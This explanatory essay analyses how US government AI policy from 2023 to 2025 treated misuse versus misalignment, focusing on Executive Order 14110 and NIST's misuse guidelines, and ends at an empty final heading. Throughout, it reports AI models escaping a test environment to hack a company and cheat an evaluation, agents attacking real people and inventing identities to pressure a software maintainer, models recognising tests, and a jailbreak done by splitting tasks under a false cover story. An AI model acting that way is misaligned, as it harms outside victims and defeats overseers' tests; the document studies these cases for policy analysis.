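# Misuse and misalignment in government AI policy, 2023 to 2025

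## Two kinds of danger, and how to tell which one a policy puts first

Between 2023 and 2025, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union wrote their first rules for the most capable AI models and set up the first public bodies to examine them. The United States began with an executive order in October 2023. The United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Institute a month later and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and added a code of practice for large models in 2025.

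Two dangers recur in these texts. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm, for instance to plan a chemical attack or run a fraud. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend, which can be dangerous even when no one intends harm.

### The same break-in, two ways

Network break-ins show the difference well, because AI models have now carried them out through both misuse and misalignment. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a group using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It judged the group to be Chinese and state-sponsored. This was misuse, because people chose the targets. Claude's training inclines it to refuse such work, so the attackers split the job into innocent-looking pieces and told the model that it worked for a security firm,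 according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

An example of the other kind became public in July 2026. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI models had left a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. The models came up with the break-in on their own while working on the test.

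The two attacks would look much the same to a victim, but they need different remedies. A government can respond to the espionage group by prosecuting its members and by requiring companies to screen customers, train models to refuse, and watch for suspicious use. Most of these measures would not help in the second case, because there was no malicious customer. Preventing that kind of attack requires understanding how a model behaves when nobody is steering it towards harm, training it better, and setting tighter limits on what it can access. A misuse-centred framing, which treats AI mainly as a tool made dangerous by its users, tends to lead to the first set of remedies and seldom to the second.

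### Cases on the border

A person might instruct a model to escape oversight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review advised by a panel with nominees from over 30 countries, lists malice, a belief that people ought to have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to a system as possible motives. The cause is misuse, since the model does what its user asked, but the outcome could still be a system that nobody can stop. An official who sorts risks by who caused them will therefore classify this case differently from one who sorts by outcome.

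A rule that requires strong security for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) reveals little about which danger its drafters had in mind, because such security helps against theft both by people and by the model itself. A person who steals the weights can strip out the model's refusals and use it for crime. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes the general form of this as the "bad principal" problem, in which the person a model obeys wants to do harm, so making the model more obedient makes matters worse. A model could also copy its own weights to an outside server, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) includes this ability among the capabilities to worry about.

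AI systems can also cause accidents without any hostile goal. A chatbot might give a patient the wrong dose because it performs poorly, and Bengio and colleagues treat such errors as reliability failures, separate from loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, likewise distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which they expect might occur even if someone solved the alignment problem.

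The distinction is hard to apply in practice. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The company at first thought the episodes were closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after further study, because the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and to continue the task regardless of the harm. It now classes both tendencies as misalignment, though it found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise. That seems right, because behaviour can be misaligned without malice if nobody intended it and a lack of skill does not explain it.

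### Why governments say "loss of control"

Government texts mostly refer to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system, while researchers talk about misalignment. The US executive order includes a version of loss of control in its definition of the models it covers, and the EU's code of practice lists it as one of four systemic risks. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the international meeting at Bletchley Park that November, gave the summit two focuses, misuse and loss of control. It explained the second as the dangers that might come from very capable systems, which people would want to see "aligned with our values and intentions". British officials evidently meant much the same thing by loss of control as researchers mean by misalignment.

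The official phrase probably appeals because it describes an outcome. A minister doesn't need a view on how training shapes a model's goals to picture a machine that nobody can switch off.

Still, loss of control is an outcome, and misalignment is one of its causes. Bengio and colleagues argue that a severe loss of control needs three conditions together: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. A misaligned model that is weak or well contained does not meet all three. Uuk and colleagues say that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, since strong enough outside measures might contain a model with the wrong goals. They note that it is disputed whether any measures would be strong enough for a very capable model.

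People can also lose control without an AI rebelling. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss the subject at length rarely define control. In their view, people are in control when they can set goals and reliably achieve them, and AI can disrupt that ability without gaining control itself. Bengio and colleagues recognise a passive form of loss of control, in which society hands so many decisions to AI systems that people can no longer step in.

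Stix and colleagues compared definitions of "loss of control" and found no agreement on how bad things must get before the term applies. The international report's definition implies that there is no clear way to regain control, while the EU code's does not. Other industries offer little help, since the term can mean an aircraft straying from its intended flight path in aviation and unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity. Stix and colleagues therefore propose a scale that runs from "deviation", which causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, to human extinction.

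The choice of reading matters in practice. In July 2026, during tests by the UK institute (AISI), AI agents targeted real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff noticed the activity after about three days and contained it within roughly an hour. This was clearly misalignment, but it fell far short of loss of control on a strict definition, and a law written only for irrecoverable disasters would not have covered it.

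### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do. Propensity is what it tends to do when it could act in more than one way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses how often, and why, AI systems use the capabilities that could undermine control. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals and usage monitoring, that stop users from getting harmful help from a model.

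Testers evaluate a model's capabilities, propensities and safeguards in different ways. To measure capability, they give the model a difficult task, often with safeguards off, and record whether it succeeds. To study propensity, they give it a chance to misbehave and watch what it does. To test safeguards, they pose as malicious users and try to get help that the model should refuse.

The July incident shows how much the answers can differ. To measure capability, AISI staff gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times across seven models. The agents had an open internet connection, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorized action against outsiders. In the worst case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's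 maintainer into accepting it. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those numbers are small, and AISI warns that its own set-up encouraged the behaviour, because a faulty prompt in some runs made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means. But a score for solving the challenge would not have revealed the behaviour. AISI discovered it because its security team spotted unusual traffic leaving the system.

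Safeguard tests have a similar blind spot, because they check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and here nobody had made one. But the two dangers are not completely separate. Anthropic calculated that the misuse filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. Refusal also depends partly on alignment. Guest and colleagues point out that a model better aligned with its developer is less likely to have unwanted goals and more likely to refuse users who mean harm. They cite an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When an outside tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field. It was doing what its user asked, which would have made it easy to misuse.

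Propensity is the hardest of the three to test. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies relevant to loss of control and focused on capabilities, partly because research on propensities is sparse. None of the 19 gave strong reason to expect its results to hold outside the laboratory. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that short tests may miss what a model does over a long task with conflicting instructions, and that future models may learn to hide the written reasoning researchers now inspect. Bengio and colleagues report that models also regularly recognise test prompts as tests, which makes good behaviour in tests weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the company later found.

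### Five questions to ask of a policy

Naming a danger is much easier for a government than acting on it. The answers to five questions, asked separately about misuse and misalignment, show how far a government went beyond naming each danger.

1. Does the text name the danger in its definition or preamble? For misalignment, "loss of control" or "evading human oversight" is enough.
2. Must anyone report on the danger or reduce it? A duty to reduce weighs more than a duty to report, and a voluntary promise weighs less than either.
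3. Is there official guidance for it? Developers need to know which threats to model, what to measure and what result should stop a release.
4. Does an agency test for it, with a deadline? Tests of bomb-making knowledge count towards misuse. Tests of whether a model deceives its overseers count towards misalignment.
5. Is there money for it, in the form of staff, grants or a budget line?

The British summit paper is an early example of how a policy's stated concerns can differ from its proposed actions. It names misuse and loss of control as its two focuses but sets no task specifically for loss of control. The actions it mentions are combating misuse by non-state actors and promoting best practice, and its suggestions for joint research include evaluating what models can do. This is weak evidence of priorities, because the paper only introduced a two-day conference and "best practice" could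 include work on loss of control.

Such gaps arise partly because a duty must be more specific than a preamble. Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to judge how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory measures are warranted, and to tell when a model has passed that point. Without a threshold, a drafter may well mention the danger only in the preamble and write the binding clauses about something easier to specify.

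The strength of the evidence also affects which danger a policy puts first. Uuk and colleagues rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", based on studies of models available up to mid-2025. The rating grades the quality of the evidence and does not estimate probability. They caution that a danger with a complicated chain of causes will look less proven than a simple one even when it is just as serious. A regulator who holds misuse and loss of control to the same standard of proof will therefore tend to act on misuse first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that people in AI policy often regard loss of control as speculative and close to science fiction. The gap can then sustain itself, because a lack of money means few good tests, and without them the evidence stays too thin to justify a duty or a budget.

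A "no" to one of the later questions therefore does not prove that officials dismissed a danger, and some "yes" answers count toward both dangers. Uuk and colleagues note that persuasion and self-replication matter to misuse as well as to loss of control, so a test for either capability addresses both, as does securing model weights. Such measures count under both headings, and a government's priorities show in the duties, tests and spending that address only one danger.

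## The US executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can apply existing laws, but it cannot make new ones or provide money. Most of the 39 pages of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) concern matters such as jobs, discrimination, privacy, immigration and the government's own use of AI. The parts most relevant to the most capable models are a definition in section 3 and a set of tasks in section 4.

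The order's opening principles cover both misuse and misalignment, though loosely. Under them, testing should help ensure that AI systems "function as intended" and are "resilient against misuse or dangerous modifications". The first phrase is broad enough to include misalignment as well as ordinary malfunction.

### Three examples of danger

The order's term for the models it covers is "dual-use foundation model". Such a model learns from broad data, generally without human labelling. It has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so. Section 3(k) gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

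1. It substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
2. It enables powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets.
3. It permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The first two describe misuse. The third is harder to classify because the wording doesn't specify who uses deception to evade human oversight. It could be the model, hiding its behaviour from the people who run it, or a person, such as a trader who uses a model to hide forbidden deals from a compliance department.

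The surrounding text gives the second reading some support. The other two examples describe a model helping people, and "permitting" fits that pattern. The sentence after the list adds that a model still counts if it comes with safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting its unsafe capabilities, so the threat it addresses is the user. Paul Scharre explained in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, that the drafters added this sentence because others can easily train away a model's refusals.

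Even so, the first reading is better. The trader evades an employer or a regulator, and a drafter would have little reason to call that evading "human" control. The word "human" adds meaning only if the evader is a machine. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, also read the clause this way. According to a footnote in the *Glossary* for its report, which the order had commissioned, the clause refers to the risk that AI systems will evade human control, for instance by deception, obfuscation or self-replication.

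NTIA called this risk "as-yet speculative" and did not discuss it in depth. It reasoned that serious harm would probably require more capable systems than any then known, with wider permissions and more resources. AI agents at the time could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. That was a fair description of 2024, but in 2026 the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did this kind of work. The evidence for the first two dangers was also thin. In November 2023, Scharre described all three as somewhat speculative, with early signs of the abilities in leading models.

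On either reading, a model meets the definition if it would be good at deceiving its overseers, whether or not it tends to deceive them. This capability test is sensible for misuse, because the user supplies the intent, but it leaves out the model's own propensity to deceive, which matters for misalignment.

### The duty to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to do so. The companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights, how they secured the training and the weights, and the results of red-team tests. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its flaws. The order's definition covers "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" as well as misuse, so tests for misalignment count. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing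 cluster also had to report it.

Congress had passed no law to regulate these models, so the administration relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support the national defence. Scharre pointed out that companies did not need approval before releasing a model, and that the order did not say what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate. The act also keeps the information confidential, so outsiders could not see what companies reported about misuse or misalignment.

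One might expect a defence law to favour misuse, but the Commerce Department's reasoning was broader. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent version of the duty in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, and gave four reasons for wanting the information:

- The defence industry needed access to such models, so the government had to know who was building them.
- Products that relied on the models might behave unpredictably and cause dangerous accidents.
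- Hostile actors might disable or manipulate the models.
- Foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use the models to develop weapons or threaten the national defence in other ways.

Only the last of these is directly about misuse. The concern with accidents comes closest to misalignment, although the department framed it as safety and reliability and did not mention models with unintended goals.

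The reports on red-teaming were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST had 270 days to write it. In the meantime, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

| Subject of the test | Danger it bears on |
|---|---|
| Lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons | Misuse |
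| Discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them | Mostly misuse, but a model could use the same skill to break out of a test environment |
| Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events | Either: the phrase could cover a propaganda campaign or an agent that acts on its own |
| Self-replication or propagation | Mostly loss of control, though a criminal might want a model that spreads like a computer worm |

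This list is the best evidence in the order that it covered more than misuse. A system that can copy itself to other machines is hard to switch off, and within months of the order the government had made developers report on that ability.

Companies had to report the results of tests they had carried out, but the order did not require them to carry out any, so a developer that never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it. The list also omitted deception, even though the definition treated it as a means of evading control. NIST's guidance was to replace the list. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) noted that the first draft guidelines for managing the risks of these models dealt with misuse.

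The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal repeated the four subjects and listed them all under its last reason, the threat from adversaries and non-state actors. It thus treated self-replication tests as a way to learn what an enemy might do with a model, and its passage on accidents does not mention them.

### Which models the duty covered

Whether a developer had to report depended on the model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, rather than on the model's dangerous abilities. Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

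A common rule of thumb gives a rough figure for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then compares the model's prediction with the actual text and works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. The department's proposal also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

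Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is a little over a third of the general threshold, so the model would not have triggered a report. With the same number of parameters, it would have needed about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26. The formula is approximate. It overstates the compute for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, and it leaves out later fine-tuning, which the 2024 proposal counted as part of training.

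The administration set a compute threshold that existing models did not reach. Scharre wrote that officials had wanted to capture future systems, and that leaked information put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. He estimated that the compute used to train large models was doubling roughly every ten months. At that rate, a fivefold gap closes in about 23 months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department still believed that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits for models and clusters.

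The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Tim Fist, also at CNAS, estimated that reaching this would take around 50,000 of the best chips of the time. Chips typically achieve about 30% of their theoretical speed during training, so such a cluster would need around 40 days to perform 10^26 operations.

The general threshold does not distinguish between misuse and misalignment. It is based on the size of a training run, which is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. A more capable model is more useful to a criminal and also more dangerous if it pursues the wrong goals.

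The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, entirely because of concerns about misuse. Fist explained that it was meant to catch narrow models built for biology, which he thought gave people a fairly clear way to do great harm in the near term. He cited research showing that a system trained to find medicines could be made to find harmful compounds instead. A model that predicts DNA sequences is unlikely to deceive its overseers.

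Even this lower bar would have missed some of the tools it was aimed at. NTIA observed in its *Recommendations* that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. By the formula above, a tool with 500 million parameters would need more than 33 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^23, and it would also fall far short of the "tens of billions of parameters" in the order's definition. NTIA found the same problem with general models. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was too small to meet the definition, yet it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was large enough, on a number of benchmarks.

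The drafters set no special threshold for misalignment, such as a lower figure for models trained to act on their own over long periods. In 2023 they would have had little basis for picking a number, whereas biological training data is easy to describe in a rule.

### Tasks for the agencies

Section 4 also assigned agencies tasks on specific dangers. The table groups the main ones by danger, with deadlines counted from 30 October 2023 unless another starting point is given.

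| Danger | Task | Agency | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: CBRN and infrastructure | Tools to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and energy-security threats, 4.1(b) | Energy | 270 days |
| Misuse: CBRN | Report on AI and CBRN threats, 4.4(a) | Homeland Security | 180 days |
| Misuse: biological | Contract for a biosecurity study by the National Academies, 4.4(a) | Defense | 120 days |
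| Misuse: biological | Framework for DNA-synthesis screening, 4.4(b) | White House science office | 180 days |
| Misuse: biological | Framework for stress tests of the screening, 4.4(b) | Homeland Security | 180 days after the screening framework |
| Misuse: cyber | Proposed rule on foreign cloud customers who train large models, 4.2(c) | Commerce | 90 days |
| Misuse: cyber | Proposed rule on identity checks by foreign resellers of cloud services, 4.2(d) | Commerce | 180 days |
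| Misuse: cyber | Report on cybersecurity for financial firms, 4.3(a) | Treasury | 150 days |
| Misuse: cyber | Pilot projects using AI to find and fix flaws in government software, 4.3(b) | Defense and Homeland Security | 180 days |
| Misuse: CBRN and cyber | Guidelines for security reviews of federal data, 4.7 | Chief Data Officer Council | 270 days |
| Mostly misuse | Report on labelling and detecting AI-made content, 4.5 | Commerce | 240 days |
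| Misuse and accidents | Risk assessments for critical infrastructure, 4.3(a) | Agencies responsible for each sector | 90 days, then yearly |
| Either | Guidelines for evaluation and red-teaming, 4.1(a) | Commerce (NIST) | 270 days |
| Either | Reports from developers, 4.2(a) | Commerce | 90 days |
| Either | Report on models with openly available weights, 4.6 | Commerce (NTIA) | 270 days |
| Loss of control alone | None | None | None |

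The misuse tasks could be quite specific, as in the rule on cloud customers. American cloud companies would have to identify to the Commerce Department any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until the department set its own criteria, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster above the 10^20 limit. Fist noticed that a customer could avoid being reported by using a smaller cluster and training for longer.

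The order covered DNA-synthesis screening most thoroughly. Some companies make DNA to order, and an attacker who has a dangerous sequence on a computer may need one of them to produce the physical material. The order directed the White House science office to create a screening framework, with criteria for recognising dangerous sequences and methods for checking customers. NIST would work out technical specifications with the industry. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Homeland Security would stress-test the screening and report on it each year.

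The order contains nothing comparable for loss of control. None of the tasks in its 39 pages is devoted to whether models deceive their developers, resist correction or pursue goals of their own. The nearest provisions are the reference to undesirable behaviours in the definition of red-teaming and the mention of self-replication in the reporting duty.

The order did address unintended harm. Section 8 required the health department to set up a programme within a year to track clinical errors caused by AI, and section 10 called for federal agencies to monitor the AI they use and offer human review of adverse decisions. These provisions deal with mistakes and unfairness in particular services. A similar programme could have collected cases of models behaving against their developers' intentions, but the order did not create one. It also did not direct research money towards the problem. It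 called for a research network on privacy technology and at least four new AI research institutes, but did not assign alignment research to any of the institutes.

The tasks that could address either misuse or misalignment still matter, especially NIST's guidelines, which might have covered misalignment in full. But the order steered these tasks toward misuse too, giving cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples when it asked for benchmarks of harmful capabilities. An agency could meet every deadline in section 4 without testing whether a model does what its developers intend.

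### What the agencies delivered

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every task due within 90 days of the order. The Commerce Department had also proposed the rule on foreign cloud customers, and nine agencies had assessed the risks of AI in critical infrastructure.

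Homeland Security finished its CBRN report in late April and published it in June. The 24-page document came from the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. It covered only the subject the order had assigned, how people might misuse AI for CBRN weapons. The report identifies the new risk as "malign actors' enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

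Its recommendations were mostly about keeping dangerous knowledge from those actors. As FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* described them, they included:

- criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as sequences linked to toxicity, out of public databases on which AI could train
- standard questions for testing language models, with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers
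- customer checks for high-risk tools and services
- a common framework for outside red-teaming before a model's release and for reporting hazards afterwards

The last proposal would have helped with misalignment too, because outside testers and a channel for reporting hazards are useful whatever the hazard is. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told FedScoop that the leading developers all wanted to do a good job on safety but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job." Defense One (2024) reported that the findings were "not enforceable mandates", though the office planned to use them to shape its own policy.

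NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* followed on 30 July 2024. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where the developer cannot see how it is used, and the developer cannot take it back. After considering 332 public comments, the agency concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to monitor the models instead.

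For each risk, officials would choose an indicator, a threshold and a set of possible responses. They would also track how long open models took to match the abilities of the best closed ones, because that was how long they had to act before a capability could no longer be withdrawn. NTIA suggested the ability of AI agents to manipulate their external environment as one indicator, so its scheme could cover loss of control. It had explained in a footnote on evasion of control that openness might matter there as well, because people could give an open model more permissions than its developer intended. But NTIA admitted that the government could not yet effectively monitor or respond to many of these risks.

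By the order's first anniversary, agencies had completed more than a hundred tasks on schedule, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). The Energy Department had used its new tools to test models for risks to nuclear security. The DNA-screening framework was final, and the condition on research funding was due to start in 2025. Both software pilots had taken place. The national security memorandum commissioned by the order had come out that month. The White House's examples of the safety and security risks it had tackled were dangerous biological materials, software vulnerabilities and foreign actors developing AI for harmful purposes.

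By then, companies had reported their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models to the Commerce Department. The rule the department proposed in September 2024 would have made this reporting regular. Each quarter, a company would notify the department if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The department would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A separate survey would cover models trained on biological sequences.

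The questions had to cover the three matters listed in the order, and a fourth heading added any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. Officials could have used this heading to ask directly about deception or unintended goals. Companies would have had to answer, but they would still have had no duty to run the tests. Officials never got to ask such questions under a final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

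## US guidance and testing in 2024

The executive order had named three dangers: CBRN weapons, cyber-attacks and the evasion of human control. It had also commissioned guidelines for developers, due within 270 days. NIST's new AI Safety Institute published a draft of these guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, on 26 July 2024, the day of the deadline. The draft was one of five products that the Commerce Department announced at the deadline, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

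### Guidelines for misuse alone

The order had called for guidelines on the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of dual-use foundation models, a phrase broad enough to include misalignment. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) covers only the risk of someone deliberately misusing a model to cause harm. It is mainly for the companies that first develop a model.

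The draft quotes the order's definition, with all three dangers, in a footnote and in the glossary, but the main text changes the third danger. In the order, deception was a means of evading human control. The draft's introduction says a model could be misused to "aid deception and obfuscation". This phrase omits human control, and the word "aid" implies that a person does the deceiving with the model's help.

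Four days later NTIA, which is also part of the Commerce Department, published its report on open models. NTIA interpreted the order's clause as referring to AI systems that themselves evade control. The department had therefore published two quite different versions of the third danger within a week.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. The draft's list of misuses includes weapons, cyber-attacks and harmful content such as child sexual abuse material, but no longer mentions deception. The third danger now appears only where the draft repeats the order's definition. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that accompanied the release, lists the main changes but not the removal of deception.

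A model can therefore fall under the guidelines because it is good at evading human control, but the guidelines give its developer no advice on how to stop it from doing so.

Both drafts also exclude accidental harms to public safety. The July draft does this in an endnote, which the January draft moves to a footnote on the page that sets out the scope. Both refer developers to more general documents, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, for the risks they leave out. The January draft makes one small exception in its appendix on chemistry and biology, which suggests that companies might also consider unintentional harm by researchers who use the model but lack safety expertise.

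### Seven objectives and a model that acts unprompted

The January draft's method is based on "threat profiles", which a developer should write before training a model. Each profile has four parts: the malicious task, the actor who might attempt it, how that actor could use the model, and how harm would follow. The developer estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, compared with what the actor could already do using other tools.

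The method works less well when no one intends harm. The table shows how each of the draft's seven objectives applies to one such case from 2026, in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

| Objective | Main advice | Applied to the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Forecast the model's capabilities, write threat profiles and assess each risk | A profile of a criminal hacker would cover the skill involved, but here there was no such person |
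| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Match each risky capability to suitable safeguards | The plan would concentrate on stopping malicious users |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access | Keep outsiders and disloyal staff from stealing the weights | Nobody broke in to reach the models; the models broke out |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test dangerous capabilities, and have a red team try to get past the safeguards | The tests could show that a model can hack, but not whether it will do so uninvited |
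| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Add safeguards, then limit or delay release if they are too weak | A decision about release comes too late for something that happens during a test |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Watch how people use the model and act on abuse | No customer was involved |
| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | Publish reports and share verified cases of misuse | The break-in was not misuse, so a developer could leave it out |

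A developer might try to fix this by listing the model itself as the threat actor in the profile, but the draft advises assessing actors by their motives, willingness to do harm, capacity and number. The intent of a model that acts unprompted is unknown, and finding it out would require propensity tests, which none of the seven objectives includes.

Objective 4 could make an incident more likely. It advises developers to maximize a model's performance by adjusting its prompts, tools and training, and to consider testing it without safeguards. This makes sense for misuse, because a determined attacker would do the same, but it also means that a model inclined to overstep its instructions is tested when it is most capable and least restricted. The UK institute's incident of July 2026 happened under such conditions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute mentions isolated and simulated environments for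 cyber tests as a way to avoid harming real systems, but gives no advice on containing a model that tries to get out.

The draft does discuss autonomy, in the sense of how much of an attacker's work the model can take over. An appendix on measurement distinguishes tests in which a person works with a model from tests in which the model works alone, but says that most misuse involves instructions or other help from a malicious actor using the system "as a tool".

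Some of the advice would still have helped against misalignment. Limits on moving large amounts of data could stop a model from copying its weights elsewhere, and logs of how staff use a model could also expose strange behaviour by the model. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out in its comments on the January draft that anticipating risks, planning for them, testing before release and monitoring afterwards help against many dangers besides misuse. But a developer who followed the draft exactly would look for bad users at each of these steps.

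### New appendices on weapons and hacking

The January draft's largest additions were two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. They show how much guidance the institute could give on a danger it had chosen to address. The chemical and biological appendix alone is 16 pages, about as long as the main text of the July draft.

It describes three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. A developer considers which barriers a model might help each of them overcome. The barriers can be technical, such as troubleshooting in the laboratory, or operational, such as getting materials. They can also be motivational, since a plan that looks too difficult may put people off.

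The appendix also explains how to measure the danger. The most direct method is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't:

1. The researchers choose participants whose expertise matches that of the attacker they are worried about.
2. They test everyone's skills at the start, instead of relying on what participants say about themselves.
3. One group works with the model and a control group works without it. The researchers keep the groups from sharing information.
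4. The groups attempt a safe substitute for the dangerous task, such as making a harmless virus that poses similar technical problems.
5. The researchers compare success rates, speed and confidence. They look closely at the best performers, because a few people may gain a great deal even when the average gain is small.

The study needs enough participants to rule out a worrying effect. The appendix also recommends several attempts at each laboratory task, since people tend to improve a lot after their first failures.

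For cyber misuse, the institute offered a way to put a number on the risk. Suppose that a certain kind of attack causes harm *B* each year, and that a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long as before, so in the same period an attacker can carry out

1 / 0.8 = 1.25

times as many attacks. If harm rises in proportion, the new total is 1.25*B*, and the model's share of it is

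1.25*B* − *B* = 0.25*B*

If the attacks had cost victims $4 billion a year, the model would add $1 billion. According to the appendix, the true figure could be lower, because each additional target may be harder to break into, or higher, because cheaper attacks may attract more attackers.

The marginal risk, 0.25*B*, is the risk a model adds to what already exists. NIST presented its emphasis on marginal risk as one of the main improvements in the January draft. This emphasis is useful for misuse because it keeps developers from blaming a model for attacks that would have happened anyway. The calculation doesn't work for misalignment, because software did not break into companies on its own initiative before capable AI agents existed. *B* is therefore close to zero, and multiplying it by 1.25 is uninformative. But the low baseline also means that almost all the risk from a misaligned model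 is marginal, so the institute's preferred framework gives no reason to treat misalignment as the smaller problem.

Another formula in the appendix, for rare disasters, multiplies the impact by the increase in likelihood. In principle this could work for misalignment too, but the likelihood would be hard to estimate because it would depend on how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance. The appendix suggests drawing on expert estimates and case studies of major cyber-attacks, but past attacks by people are a poor guide to what a model will do unprompted.

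### What commenters asked for

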